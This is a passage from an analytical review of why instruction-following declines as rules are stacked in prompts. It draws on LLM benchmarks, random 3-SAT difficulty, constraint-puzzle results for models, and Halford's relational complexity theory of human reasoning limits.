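Formatting also caused problems. Models had to put their final text between markers, and when the markers were missing, the program scored the whole response, including any reasoning. Fewer than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses had the markers. Its responses without them tended to fail many rules together, while those with them often passed every rule.

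Even a weak correlation matters when eight rules must all hold. A beta-binomial model, which Harada and colleagues also tried, lets the success rate vary from one response to the next. With an average success rate of 41% and a correlation of 0.067 between any two rules, it predicts that about 0.5% of responses will follow all eight, six times the rate expected if the rules were independent. Applied to each of the 15 language models separately, it predicts an average of 2.7%. The remaining gap may come from how Vasileva combined the language models' results. For each pair of rules, the published correlation is the median across models, so a few models with strongly clustered failures have little effect on it.

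The study also compares its results with an independence baseline, but that baseline appears to be wrong. With only one rule, the all-rules rate and the per-rule rate are the same, so the prediction should match the actual rate, but the actual rate is 26 points higher. The prediction was probably based on rates averaged over lists of every length.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found clustering when it tested 14 models on conversations with one to three rules about format. All 14 did better than independence predicts, by about 3 percentage points with two rules and 6 with three. With three rules, most models kept about a third of their one-rule success rate, whether that rate was 16% or 41%. Under independence, a model that started at 16% would have kept less than 3% of its rate, and one that started at 41% would have kept about 17%. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference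 to the tasks, some of which are hard whatever the rule. Their selection of tasks may also have contributed, since they kept only those where a strong model had satisfied every rule in at least one of eight attempts, which would tend to remove the hardest combinations.

Failures can also cluster almost completely. In an earlier version of Vasileva's study, models that can process images had to pick out objects in a computer-generated scene according to several rules. The average φ was 0.89, compared with 0.017 for the text rules in that version. Models that misread the scene tended to fail every rule, while performance barely fell as rules were added for models that perceived it accurately.

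When errors cluster in the same responses, perfect responses are more common than independence predicts, so clustering can't explain why they become rare. Vasileva is right that accumulated errors can make the share of responses that follow every rule fall sharply, even when no two rules conflict. The weaker step in the argument is inferring from a low correlation that the rules don't interfere with one another.

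### Pairs of rules that conflict

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used 22 rules that a program can check, such as "no more than 50 words", "all lowercase" and "valid JSON", and gave random lists of 1 to 20 of them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. They kept combinations that no response could satisfy, reasoning that real prompts contain them too. All three models followed a single rule about 96% of the time, but the per-rule rates fell to 60%, 43% and 20% with 20 rules.

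Following one rule can make it impossible to follow others. In one response, GPT-5-mini followed four of its eight rules and broke the other four. One rule required JSON, and using it ruled out the heading for assumptions and the separate summary line at the end that other rules called for. The response also had capital letters, which another rule banned, and its first line was 29 words long, though the limit for a title was ten.

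To map such conflicts, Anand and Chattaraj tested all 231 pairs of rules. For each pair, they multiplied the success rates for each rule given alone to predict how often responses would satisfy both, then compared the prediction with the actual rate. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible to satisfy, nine of which involved JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did significantly worse than predicted on 26 of the other 216.

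Those 26 pairs are 12.0% of the 216, but the paper's 95% confidence interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, does not include 12.0%. A standard calculation for 26 out of 216 gives roughly 8% to 17%. The printed interval is centred on about 8%, so it may belong to a different count, and the researchers acknowledge that the number of conflicts depends on the significance test used. They had predicted that at least 15% of pairs would conflict. They reach 15% only by including the impossible pairs, which brings the total to 41 out of 231, or 17.7%.

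Some pairs of rules still conflict strongly. When given only one rule, Claude always complied, whether the rule was to produce exactly five bullet points or to include a section listing at least two assumptions. Given both rules, it never satisfied both. Assumptions written as bullet points would have counted towards the five, so Claude would have needed to plan the two lists together. The rates in the paper's list of the strongest conflicts come in steps of 0.05, which suggests only about 20 responses per pair. That is enough to establish a fall from 100% to zero, but too few to measure smaller effects well.

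Some rules also made others easier to follow. For example, a required section can give a model a place to name its sources. Claude did better than predicted on 42 pairs and worse on 26, and the other two models also had more helpful pairs than harmful ones. The pattern was only moderately similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.23 to 0.28 across all the pairs. Those figures include the impossible pairs, which make the models look more alike because they nearly always fail.

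GPT-5-mini had the fewest harmful pairs, 23, but the steepest decline. Anand and Chattaraj attribute this to accumulation. But multiplying independent errors lowers only the rate of following all the rules at once, and the 20% is a per-rule rate, so something must have made GPT-5-mini worse at following individual rules. The cause could be conflicts among three or more rules, which tests of pairs wouldn't find, or a limit on how many rules the model can handle.

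### Why the two studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of rules, because a study that removes incompatible rules will find less interference. A random list of eight of Anand and Chattaraj's 22 rules contains, on average, nearly two pairs that can't both be followed, and a list of twenty contains about twelve. Vasileva's screening removes such pairs before any model is tested. For example, it never combines a JSON-only format, the largest source of conflict in Anand and Chattaraj's study, with twelve other kinds of rule.

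Impossible pairs still can't explain the whole decline on the unscreened lists. Going by the list of impossible pairs, a response to all 22 rules could satisfy up to 18 if it gave up the JSON, the lowercase text, the code formatting and one of the two word limits. A response that kept the JSON could satisfy at most 12, or 55%. At twenty rules, Claude's 60% is about what a model might get by choosing badly between incompatible rules, but GPT-5-mini's 20% is far lower. Screening also doesn't address the 26 conflicts between rules that a response could have satisfied together.

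The two studies also measured different things. Let a and b be the rates for two rules when each is given alone, a′ and b′ their rates when both are in the prompt, and j the share of responses that satisfy both. Then

j − ab = (j − a′b′) + (a′b′ − ab)

The first bracket is positive if the rules tend to be followed or broken in the same responses, which Vasileva's correlation measures. The second bracket is negative if each rule is followed less often because the others are in the prompt. Anand and Chattaraj measured the sum of the two.

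Claude always wrote valid JSON when that was the only rule, and always kept the title to ten words or fewer when that was the only rule, but it never did both at once. Suppose that it always produced the JSON and never the short title. The first bracket is then zero and the second is −1. This is as severe as interference can be, but φ would be undefined, because neither rule's result varies and the formula would divide by zero. The average φ can therefore be low even when there is a good deal of interference. Helpful and harmful pairs can also cancel out in the average, and the figures for individual pairs are uncertain because, at six rules, any particular pair appeared together in only about a dozen of Vasileva's prompts.

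Interference may also run mainly in one direction, as it would if the JSON spoils the title but the title leaves the JSON alone. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, set out to measure this. They generate 11 responses to one prompt and calculate how much less often rule B succeeds among the responses that satisfy rule A. For rules that a response either meets or breaks, however, this relative drop is

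1 − P(A and B) / [P(A)P(B)]

which is the same whichever rule comes first. To find out which rule does the damage, a researcher has to take one out of the prompt and see whether the other recovers.

Even without the incompatible combinations, models in both ManyIFEval and Vasileva's test followed each rule less often as rules were added. Neither the multiplication of small errors nor impossible demands should explain that decline. The models may have reached some limit of their own, but compatible rules can also leave very few acceptable responses, which makes one harder to find.

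## Does the task itself get harder as rules are added?

When rules interact, each new one can eliminate answers that satisfied all the others. The task then gets harder even for a person or model that never forgets a rule, because fewer answers are right. Rules that don't interact don't have this effect, so researchers can use them to check whether performance still falls when the task stays equally hard.

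The 79-character limit on lines of code shows how hard it is to tell the two causes apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on this rule fell from 97% to 2% when five other style rules also applied, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 99% to 20%. Yet the six rules are compatible, and Harada and colleagues found that the models' programs still passed their functional tests about as often as before.

One of the other five rules requires the MIT License notice, a standard legal text. In its usual layout, the full notice has a line of 78 characters. Putting it in a Python comment adds a "#" and a space, which makes the line 80 characters, one over the limit. To follow both rules, a model has to rewrap a text that it has probably seen thousands of times in the same layout. Plenty of programs satisfy all six rules, but the most familiar way of writing one may not, which could account for much of the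 drop.

### Counting the answers that remain

In a puzzle called 3-SAT, we can calculate how quickly the right answers disappear as rules are added. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) presents the puzzle as ordering food for a group. One guest, Jay, is satisfied if the order includes nachos, includes ratatouille or leaves out pie. Of the eight possible combinations of these three dishes, Jay rejects only one, pie without the other two. In the standard terms, each dish is a variable, which can be true or false, and each guest is a clause, which rejects one of the eight combinations of its three variables.

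With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible orders. Any one of them satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, and m independent clauses with probability (7/8)ᵐ, so

expected number of solutions = 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

The table gives the results for 20 variables.

| Clauses | Clauses per variable | Expected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 1 | about 72,600 |
| 40 | 2 | about 5,020 |
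| 60 | 3 | about 348 |
| 85 | 4.25 | about 12 |
| 104 | 5.2 | about 1 |

With 60 clauses, a random guess satisfies all of them about once in 3,000 tries. With 85 clauses, it does so about once in 85,000 tries, so 42% more clauses make a correct guess 28 times rarer.

Some formulas have very many solutions and others have none. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, formulas have an average of about 220,000 solutions, but roughly half have none.

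### Why the difficulty peaks

As clauses are added to a large random formula, the chance that it has a solution falls suddenly from nearly one to nearly zero. Physicists predicted that this happens at about 4.267 clauses per variable. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) reports that Carenini and then OpenAI proved this year that the drop settles at a fixed ratio. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) proves that the ratio is no higher than 4.268. The lower bound is much further from the prediction, at 3.52.

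Gamarnik's account of the proof also explains how a single extra rule can make a formula impossible to satisfy. A variable is "frozen" if it has the same value in every remaining solution. A new clause removes the last solutions only if all three of its variables are frozen at the wrong value. If f of the n variables are frozen, the probability of this is (f/2n)³, so an extra rule is more likely to make the formula impossible when the earlier rules have frozen more variables. With 20 variables, the probability is zero if none are frozen, about 1.6% if ten are, and 12.5% if all of them are.

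Finding a solution, or proving that none exists, takes the most work near the same ratio. A typical solver gives one variable a value, works out what follows, and repeats this until it reaches a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. With few clauses, many sets of choices lead to a solution. Near the threshold, few or none do, and the solver may make many choices before a contradiction shows that an early one was wrong. With many more clauses, contradictions appear after only a few choices, so the solver can reject a large group of combinations at once. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, found this pattern when they ran a standard solver on formulas with 75 variables. The solver needed the most choices near the threshold.

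More rules can therefore make a problem easier, but only if "there is no answer" is an acceptable reply. Most tests of rule-following in language models require a response whatever the rules are, and several exclude impossible combinations, so adding rules doesn't make them easier in this way. Writing is also much less constrained than 3-SAT. Even a 50-word note with ten compatible rules usually has an enormous number of acceptable versions, and the difficulty depends less on how many there are than on how much they differ from what the writer would otherwise have produced.

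### People on constraint puzzles

In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) gave people 3-SAT puzzles with five variables. Each clause appeared as a light bulb with three switches under it, and participants had up to 110 seconds to decide whether any setting of the switches would light all the bulbs. Other participants had to decide whether a route through 20 cities could be shorter than a given length. They compared both groups with people from an earlier study, who had decided whether a set of items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit.

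Average accuracy was between 83% and 87% on all three tasks, but lower on puzzles near the threshold. The odds of a correct answer on those puzzles, compared with the others, were about a fifth as high for 3-SAT, an eighth as high for the routes and a quarter as high for the items. Among puzzles that had a solution, people did better when there were more solutions.

The number of clauses had no significant effect on accuracy in 3-SAT. A modest effect is still possible, since the 95% interval allows for ten extra clauses to cut the odds of a correct answer by about 40%. But the result suggests that how the rules relate to each other matters more than how many there are.

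People were about as accurate on puzzles with far too many clauses as on puzzles with very few. But they took about 8 seconds longer on the ones with too many clauses than on those near the threshold, probably because there was more to read. Each extra clause added about 2 seconds.

The bulbs and switches stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to memorise the rules. Five switches have only 32 settings, and anyone who checked them all correctly would never be wrong. A harder task requires more work, but whether a person fails depends on how much of that work they can do accurately in the time available.

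### Language models on constraint puzzles

Hazra and colleagues tested five language models on about 5,000 random formulas with up to ten variables. Most did well on formulas with very few or very many clauses, but were right only about 10% of the time near the threshold. They also did better on formulas with more solutions. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, was more accurate on the hard formulas than the others were on the easy ones, and its accuracy barely depended on the number of solutions.

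A model can do well at the two extremes without much reasoning. With few clauses, almost any order satisfies everyone, and with very many, "no order will" is a safe answer. Neither guess works near the threshold, so the models may have been relying on these shortcuts.

Zhang and colleagues found that most models don't take the second shortcut on larger formulas. They gave 12 models formulas with 75 variables and between 3.5 and 5.5 clauses per variable. At five or more clauses per variable, almost none of the formulas had a solution, but most models kept answering that they did, so their accuracy fell towards zero. Only the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 roughly followed the true pattern, and even GPT-5 was slow to start rejecting formulas.

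Zhang and colleagues also made pairs of nearly identical formulas, one with a solution and one without, so that a model couldn't score well by always giving the same answer. A model succeeded on a pair only if it judged both formulas correctly, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. GPT-5 succeeded on 79% of pairs with 25 variables and 35% of pairs with 50. The second figure is rough because only about a fifth of the runs with 50 variables finished in time.

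GPT-5 still did well on 2-SAT problems with 50 variables. Each 2-SAT clause has only two conditions, so if one fails the other must hold, and following these inferences quickly exposes any contradiction. The number of variables alone can't explain GPT-5's trouble with 3-SAT, although 2-SAT formulas also need far fewer clauses to become impossible to satisfy.

These are the most recent results on 3-SAT, but GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and newer models may do much better.

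Logic-grid puzzles require a similar search. The solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and what each person owns. A puzzle with five houses and five attributes per house has 120⁵, or about 25 billion, possible arrangements. *ZebraLogic* (2025) reports that accuracy fell sharply as these puzzles became more complex, even with larger models or more computation before answering.

In *Logic.py* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 70B solved 24.9% of ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles unaided, but 91.4% when it passed the clues to a constraint solver, which did the search. The model must have understood nearly all the clues in most puzzles, so its main difficulty was combining them. The search may have been too long for it, but using the solver also meant it no longer had to keep track of all the clues at once. The improvement is therefore consistent with either a harder task or a capacity limit.

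Models don't always do more work when a task needs it. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if an invented grammar can produce a particular string of symbols. With standard methods, the work grows in proportion to the number of grammar rules and to the cube of the string's length. Accuracy fell to about chance (50%) as the number of rules for combining symbols approached 500. OpenAI's o3 did best overall, with 70% accuracy.

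As the strings got longer, the models at first wrote more reasoning, then less, long before they reached their output limits. The researchers could read the reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models, which switched from applying the grammar to guessing at about the point where they began to write less. Part of the decline therefore came from models abandoning a method that had worked on shorter strings.

Unlike the rules in a writing task, each grammar rule in RELIC permits something, so adding one can only increase the number of strings the grammar can produce. RELIC is good evidence that more rules can require more work, but it doesn't test what happens when added rules leave fewer acceptable answers.

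### Rules that don't make each other harder

Kutomanov's word-replacement test removes both problems. Each rule swaps one word for another in a meaningless text. No replacement word occurs in the original text, so one rule can never trigger another. The text has exactly one correct version however many rules there are, and the model can look up each replacement in the list.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini still got worse as the list of rules grew. Kutomanov gave it 2,958 tasks with a total of 642,430 words to replace. Each doubling of the number of rules reduced the odds of a correct replacement by about 35%, in a statistical model that controlled for the text's length, the share of words to be replaced and each rule's place in the list. GPT-4o mini followed the first eight rules on a list about equally reliably, but the odds of a correct replacement for rules in places 65 to 128 were about a third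 of those for the first rule.

Other kinds of load mattered more than the number of rules. Once a text was longer than about 270 words, doubling its length lowered accuracy nearly four times as much, in log-odds, as doubling the number of rules. In about a third of the tasks, GPT-4o mini lost its place in the text or stopped early, and Kutomanov counted every replacement after that point as wrong. These failures were no more common with longer lists of rules when the length of the text and the share of words to be replaced were the same, so they don't explain the effect of the number of rules.

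The capacity figures given earlier (37 or 38 rules at 95% correct, and 18 or 19 when every word has to be replaced) are easy to misread because they combine penalties for the positions of all the rules on the list, while any single replacement depends on the position of only one. Kutomanov starts with the log-odds of success under the lightest load, subtracts these penalties and another for the length of the list, and finds the number of rules at which the remainder corresponds to 95%. According to the fitted curves, a replacement at the start of a short text with few words to change would still be correct more than 95% of the time with 128 rules. The capacity figures are useful for comparing models tested under the same conditions, but the measured decline is better evidence that extra rules do harm.

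Testing one model is enough to show that performance can fall as rules are added even when the set of right answers doesn't shrink, but not to explain why. A longer list of rules might exceed what the model can hold, draw its attention away from the rule it needs, or be unlike anything in its training. It also makes the prompt longer, which might itself lower performance.

Results from GPT-4o mini also can't show how large the effect is in current models. OpenAI released it in July 2024 as a small, cheap model, and it doesn't reason before it answers. The prompt also required it to output only the rewritten text, so it couldn't work through the list first. A newer model could look up each word in turn before answering, and its performance might not decline until the list was far longer, as happened with required words between 2025 and 2026.

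## How many interacting variables can a person relate at once?

An adult facing an unfamiliar problem can relate about four variables at once, according to the theory in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998). The theory measures mental load by the number of variables a person must relate in a single step. A task can also be hard because it has many steps or a lot to remember, but neither counts towards this load.

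Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each step only adds one to a running total, so the load stays low. Adding 79 and 86 in your head requires both processing and storage. Working out 9 + 6 is processing, because the two numbers together determine the answer. Remembering that answer while you add 70 and 80 is storage.

By this measure, following a long list of rules can be easy. In Kutomanov's word-replacement test, a person with the list in front of them would only have to relate one word to its replacement at a time, whether the list had ten rules or a hundred.

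### From one variable to four

A relation with one variable is called unary, and it can only describe something, as in "this restaurant is cheap" or "Fido is a dog". Halford and colleagues illustrate larger relations with the example of choosing a restaurant. If your choice depends on how much money you have, the relation is binary, because it connects money and restaurants. If an important occasion also leads you to choose somewhere more expensive, especially when you have plenty of money, the relation is ternary. If hunger also makes you spend freely, unless you're really poor, the relation is quaternary, because money, importance, hunger and the restaurant all vary together.

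A relation's arity is the number of variables it relates. "Bigger than" has an arity of two, x + y = z has three, and the proportion a/b = c/d has four.

A relation that mentions more variables isn't always more complex. Suppose you know three facts: John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. You could split this seemingly ternary relation between person, game and place into two binary lists, one of who played which game and one of where each game was played. You could then rebuild the three facts exactly from those lists.

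Suppose that Mark also played soccer at the school. The first list still has John playing soccer, and the second now has soccer at both the park and the school. Joining them produces the false fact that John played soccer at the school. Splitting the facts by person or by place also fails, so the three variables have to stay together and the relation really is ternary. Halford and colleagues use this test to find what they call effective complexity, the smallest number of variables to which people can reduce a relation without losing information. People can split separable rules without such a loss, because they can apply each one without consulting the others.

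### A sentence that resists being taken in steps

"The boy the girl the man saw met slept" is grammatical, but most English speakers find it very hard to understand. It means that the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. "The man saw the girl who met the boy who slept" is easy to understand, although it describes the same events with the same nouns and verbs.

Both versions have five roles to fill, the subjects of three verbs and the objects of two. In the easy version, the reader can fill most of them as the words arrive. In the hard version, three nouns come before any verb. Halford and colleagues count 18 ways to assign the nouns to the roles, assuming no noun is the subject of two verbs, the object of two verbs, or both subject and object of the same verb. Grammar allows only one of the 18, but they argue readers have to consider all five roles together to find it.

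Halford and colleagues' own worked solution, however, goes one step at a time. "The man saw" makes the man the subject of "saw", which leaves six possibilities. "The girl the man saw" makes the girl its object, which leaves three, and making the boy the object of "met" leaves one. A reader who knew to start in the middle and work outwards could therefore interpret the sentence in small steps. Halford and colleagues say that English speakers don't generally have such a strategy, so the figure of five depends on the reader as well as the sentence.

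In 1994, Andrews and Halford asked people to rate sentences for difficulty. The ratings rose with the number of roles, and rose more steeply for nested sentences such as "The clown that the teacher that the actor liked watched laughed." People called sentences incomprehensible only if they had four or five roles. Five-role sentences received 88% of those judgments, nearly all of them for nested sentences.

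This fits the theory, but readers of nested sentences also have to remember the first noun for longer before they reach its verb. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether people had trouble relating the words or remembering them.

### Segmentation and chunking

People manage tasks that involve more than four variables. Halford and colleagues propose that they do so by segmentation and chunking.

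Segmentation means splitting a task into steps that each fit within the limit. In the earlier example of writing exactly 50 words with each sentence longer than the one before, you can first decide on four sentences of 8, 11, 14 and 17 words, then write them one at a time, each to its own target.

Sometimes the hardest part of a problem is finding the steps. One example is the puzzle "If Friday is five days after the day before yesterday, what day is tomorrow?" If we number the days starting with Sunday as 1, so that Friday is 6, and call tomorrow x, the puzzle becomes x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6. So x is 4, and tomorrow is Wednesday. Most adults would find the equation much easier than the puzzle, although the two have the same structure.

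John Sweller, who helped develop the idea of element interactivity, argued in a commentary that problems with the same structure must have the same relational complexity. Halford and colleagues disagreed in their reply, *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*. They wrote that people already know the steps for solving the equation, and none of those steps relates more than three variables. For the puzzle in words, people have to work out how all its parts fit together before they can find the steps.

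Chunking means treating several variables as one. Speed is distance divided by time, which is a relation between three variables, but a speedometer shows it as a single number. A driver can use that number without thinking about distance or time, and a physics student can use speed to define acceleration, then acceleration to define force. But people can't reason about the relations inside a chunk while they treat it as one variable. To work out what happens to speed if you go twice as far in half the time, you have to go back to all three variables. Chunking also takes practice with things that regularly go together, so it helps little with a new combination.

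People can do the same task in different ways, so Halford and colleagues define a task's complexity as the number of variables in the hardest step of the least demanding strategy available to humans. Otherwise, a researcher could make almost any task look complex by choosing an awkward method. Halford and colleagues also assume that people don't process more at once than they need to. Any figure for a task is therefore an upper limit, since it falls if someone finds an easier method that people can use.

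### What an extra variable costs in a neural network

To explain why relating more variables should be so demanding, Halford and colleagues used a model of how a network of simple units could represent a relation. The model represents each concept as a list of n numbers. To store "John loves Mary", it multiplies every number in the list for "loves" by every number in the list for "John" and every number in the list for "Mary", and gives each product its own unit:

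Tᵢⱼₖ = lovesᵢ × Johnⱼ × Maryₖ

This is a tensor product. To find out whom John loves, the network multiplies by "loves" and "John" again and adds up the results:

Σᵢ Σⱼ lovesᵢ × Johnⱼ × Tᵢⱼₖ = Maryₖ

The answer is exact if each list, treated as a vector, has length one and the lists for different concepts are at right angles to each other.

The tensor product keeps each pair together, and the network can store more facts about love in the same units. A smaller network could link John to the role of lover and Mary to the role of loved. But if it also stored "Tom loves Wendy" in the same units, it would contain two lovers and two loved people with no record of who loves whom.

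A relation between *a* variables needs *n*ᵃ⁺¹ units, so each added variable multiplies the number of units by *n*. The extra one in the exponent is for the name of the relation. The table shows the number of units needed for lists of 16 numbers (*n* = 16).

| Variables in the relation | Units needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 256 |
| 2 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 | 16,777,216 |

In the model, two separate binary relations need 8,192 units in total. One quaternary relation involves the same number of variables but needs 128 times as many. This is a reason to expect four interacting variables to be much harder to handle than two unconnected pairs.

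This theory doesn't explain why the limit should be four. About a million units are enough to relate three variables if each list has 32 numbers, four if each has 16, and nine if each has 4. The figure of four comes from experiments on people, and other theories explain it by a fixed number of memory slots or by interference between items.

The simulations also suggest that relating several variables may require fewer units than the full network contains. Halford and colleagues removed up to 15 of every 16 units from a network built for four variables, leaving no more units than an intact network for three variables has. The reduced network could still reliably tell the facts it had stored from other statements. They take this as a reason to expect a soft limit, with performance getting gradually worse as variables are added.

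### Separating the load from memory

In 1986, before the theory existed, Maybery, Bain and Halford ran one of the better tests of it. They gave adults pairs of statements such as "Tom is smarter than John" and "John is smarter than Stan". Each statement is a binary relation, but putting the three people in order requires combining both statements into a ternary relation. While participants worked, they also had to say "beep" whenever they heard a tone. A slower response indicated that the main task was taking up more of their capacity.

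In a control task, the two statements could not be combined, as in "Tom is smarter than John" and "Peter is smarter than Stan". Participants were especially slow to respond during the second statement only when they had to combine it with the first. The extra load can't have come from the number of names, because the control task had four people to remember and the main task had three.

Young children show a similar difference. In a 1984 study by Halford, children under five almost always succeeded when they could deal with one relation at a time, but rarely succeeded when a decision required two at once. A child who hears that red goes above green and green goes above blue can build the tower by following one instruction and then the other. To predict whether red will be above blue, the child has to combine them.

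These experiments support the distinction between relating and storing, but they only compare two variables with three, so they can't show where the limit lies for adults.

### Thirty academics and a set of graphs

In 1998, Halford and colleagues based their estimate of four variables mainly on studies of memory. They argued that a variable is much like a chunk, because each is an independent unit that can hold any amount of information, so the limit of about four chunks should apply to variables too.

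They also asked 30 academic staff and graduate students about statistical interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, if fertiliser increases plant growth more in sun than in shade, the interaction is two-way. If that difference between sun and shade is larger in clay than in sand, the interaction is three-way. When asked for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence, 10 people said two-way, 14 said three-way and 6 said four-way. A three-way interaction relates four variables, because the outcome, here growth, also counts.

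People may misjudge their own limits, so Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested them in *How many variables can humans process?* According to the press report *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), thirty academics completed sentences to match graphs of interactions between made-up variables, then said how confident they were. The researchers chose interactions because no factor makes sense alone, which makes the problem hard to split into parts. They used unfamiliar material to prevent chunking.

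Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and confidence fell too. On five-way interactions, the academics did no better than chance. After the harder problems, they made comments such as "I kept losing information."

This is the most direct evidence for a limit of about four, but the number depends on how we count variables. A four-way interaction has four variables by the 2005 paper's count and five by the 1998 method, which includes the outcome. So if people can sometimes solve four-way problems, the limit is four or five, depending on the method.

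The more complex problems were also longer. If each factor has two values, a three-way interaction has 8 combinations, a four-way has 16 and a five-way has 32. Someone who reads each value correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would read all 8 correctly 78% of the time, but all 32 only 38% of the time. Such errors could therefore cause part of the decline. At that rate, though, people should still do better than chance on five-way problems, so they probably had some further difficulty.

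Someone who knows how can also split an interaction into steps. You can subtract eight values in pairs to get four differences, subtract those to get two, and subtract again to get the three-way interaction. No subtraction involves more than three numbers, and you can write down the intermediate results. Halford told the University of Queensland (2005) that very complex interactions are logically possible but "not cognitively manageable." The experiment supports this for people facing a new problem without a ready method. It is weaker evidence about experts such as air traffic controllers, whom the press report mentions, because years of practice give them ways to chunk what they see.

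### Who decides how many variables there are?

In commentaries published with the 1998 article, several researchers questioned whether the count of variables is objective. Halford and colleagues call the problem of whether 4/8 equals 12/24 quaternary because it relates four numbers. Juan Pascual-Leone argued that the two ratios are variables as well, which makes six. But a person could first work out that 4/8 is 0.5, then that 12/24 is 0.5, and then compare the results, so that no step relates more than three numbers. The count is therefore six, four or three, depending on who counts and how the problem is solved.

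Pascual-Leone complained that chunking and segmentation had become "theoretical loopholes", because defenders of the theory could use them to explain away any result that didn't fit. An experiment with three-year-olds shows why this is a serious worry. According to the theory, children that age can't usually process ternary relations. In their commentary on Halford and colleagues, Gentner and Rattermann described a game in which the experimenter and the child each had three objects arranged from largest to smallest. The experimenter put a sticker under one of her objects, and the child had to look under the object in the same position in the child's own set.

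The sizes were misleading. If the experimenter's objects had sizes 4, 3 and 2, the child's had sizes 3, 2 and 1, so the experimenter's middle object was as big as the child's largest. Three-year-olds chose correctly 43% of the time and five-year-olds 82%. But when three-year-olds learned to call the objects "Daddy", "Mommy" and "Baby", they were right 84% of the time. Some of these children came back four to eight weeks later and still scored 62%, compared with 28% for children who had never learned the labels.

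Gentner and Rattermann concluded that the younger children lacked knowledge rather than capacity. Halford had suggested that such children might treat the other two objects as a single chunk, which would make the relation binary. Gentner and Rattermann found this implausible because the children would have to form a new chunk whenever the sticker moved. In another commentary, Usha Goswami said such arguments can't be settled without an independent test of how many variables a child is relating.

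In their reply, Halford and colleagues said researchers must first establish how people do a task, and only then count the variables in its hardest step. Interacting variables must be considered together, which limits how freely an analyst can divide a problem. They also said they had predicted effects of complexity in several tasks, including one about balancing weights on a beam, before anyone observed the effects. As for the children, they replied that knowledge and capacity interact, so it makes no sense to ask which matters more.

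That is a good answer where researchers establish the method first. It is less convincing for the three-year-olds, because the chunk was proposed after the children had succeeded, as an interpretation of their success.

The reply also shows that the count can depend heavily on context. Anderson and colleagues measured complexity by the number of symbols in an equation, which is the same for x + 4 = 7 and x + 1 = 7. Halford and colleagues answered that people solving a series of equations relate three variables if all the numbers change, but only two if the number added to x is always 1, because they can build that constant into their method. This seems reasonable, but it means that x + 1 = 7 has a complexity of two in one series and three in another. Similarly, a rule that never changes may add very little to the load of an experienced person, but more to that of someone who has just received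 it.

If the measure works across tasks, two tasks with the same arity should also be equally demanding. Berch and Foley compared ordering problems, like the one about Tom, John and Stan, with category problems, such as whether a bowl holds more apples or more fruit, which are both ternary according to the theory. They found some inconclusive evidence that the two kinds of problem make different demands.

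### The Latin Square Task

One way to reduce such disputes is to keep a task's rules and materials the same while changing its complexity. In *The Measurement of Task Complexity and Cognitive Ability*, a thesis on adult reasoning, Damian Birney developed the Latin Square Task to test the theory. He published an account of the task with Halford and Andrews in 2006. It uses a four-by-four grid, partly filled with four different shapes. Each shape must appear exactly once in every row and column, and the solver has to work out which shape belongs in a marked cell.

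In the simplest problems, the marked cell's row contains the other three shapes, so the solver needs only that row. In harder problems, the solver must combine a row and a column. If the row contains a square and a triangle and the column contains a cross, only the circle is left. The hardest problems involve several rows and columns, as in this example.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
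|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ? | | | |
| Row 2 | | circle | | |
| Row 3 | | | circle | |
| Row 4 | | | | circle |

The shapes in row 1 and column 1 don't rule out any shape for the marked cell. But row 1 must contain a circle, and columns 2, 3 and 4 each already have one, so the circle must go in the marked cell.

The solver can see the whole grid and needs no special knowledge, so neither memory for the clues nor expertise should matter much. But a solver could either consider all three circles together or go along the top row and rule out one cell at a time. The second method never relates more than a few things at once, so a researcher would have to find out which method people use before calling the problem quaternary.

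The task has been more useful for comparing people. Andrews, Birney and Halford (2006) used it to study whether nested sentences are hard because people must relate the parts or because they must remember them, which the sentence ratings had left open. In three studies, people read sentences of 16 types and answered a question about each. Some contained phrases like "the dog that the cat chased", where the first noun is the object of the verb. Others contained phrases like "the dog that chased the cat", which are easier because the first noun is the subject.

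Participants also took tests of memory span and a test of relating variables, either the Latin Square Task or a task that required combining statements. Both kinds of test predicted how well people understood the harder sentences. After the researchers controlled for each person's understanding of the easier ones, only the relational tests still predicted it.

This is good evidence that relating words is a different difficulty from remembering them. It is less clear that the relational tests measure a specific limit on the number of variables, because people who reason well in general might do better on both the puzzles and the sentences. According to Cocchi's record of the data, researchers who later scanned people's brains during the Latin Square Task also gave them Raven's matrices, a standard test of reasoning with unfamiliar patterns. Comparing scores on the two tests can show how closely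 they are related, but finding the limit requires an experiment that changes only the number of interacting variables.

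## Why do people neglect rules they can still recite?

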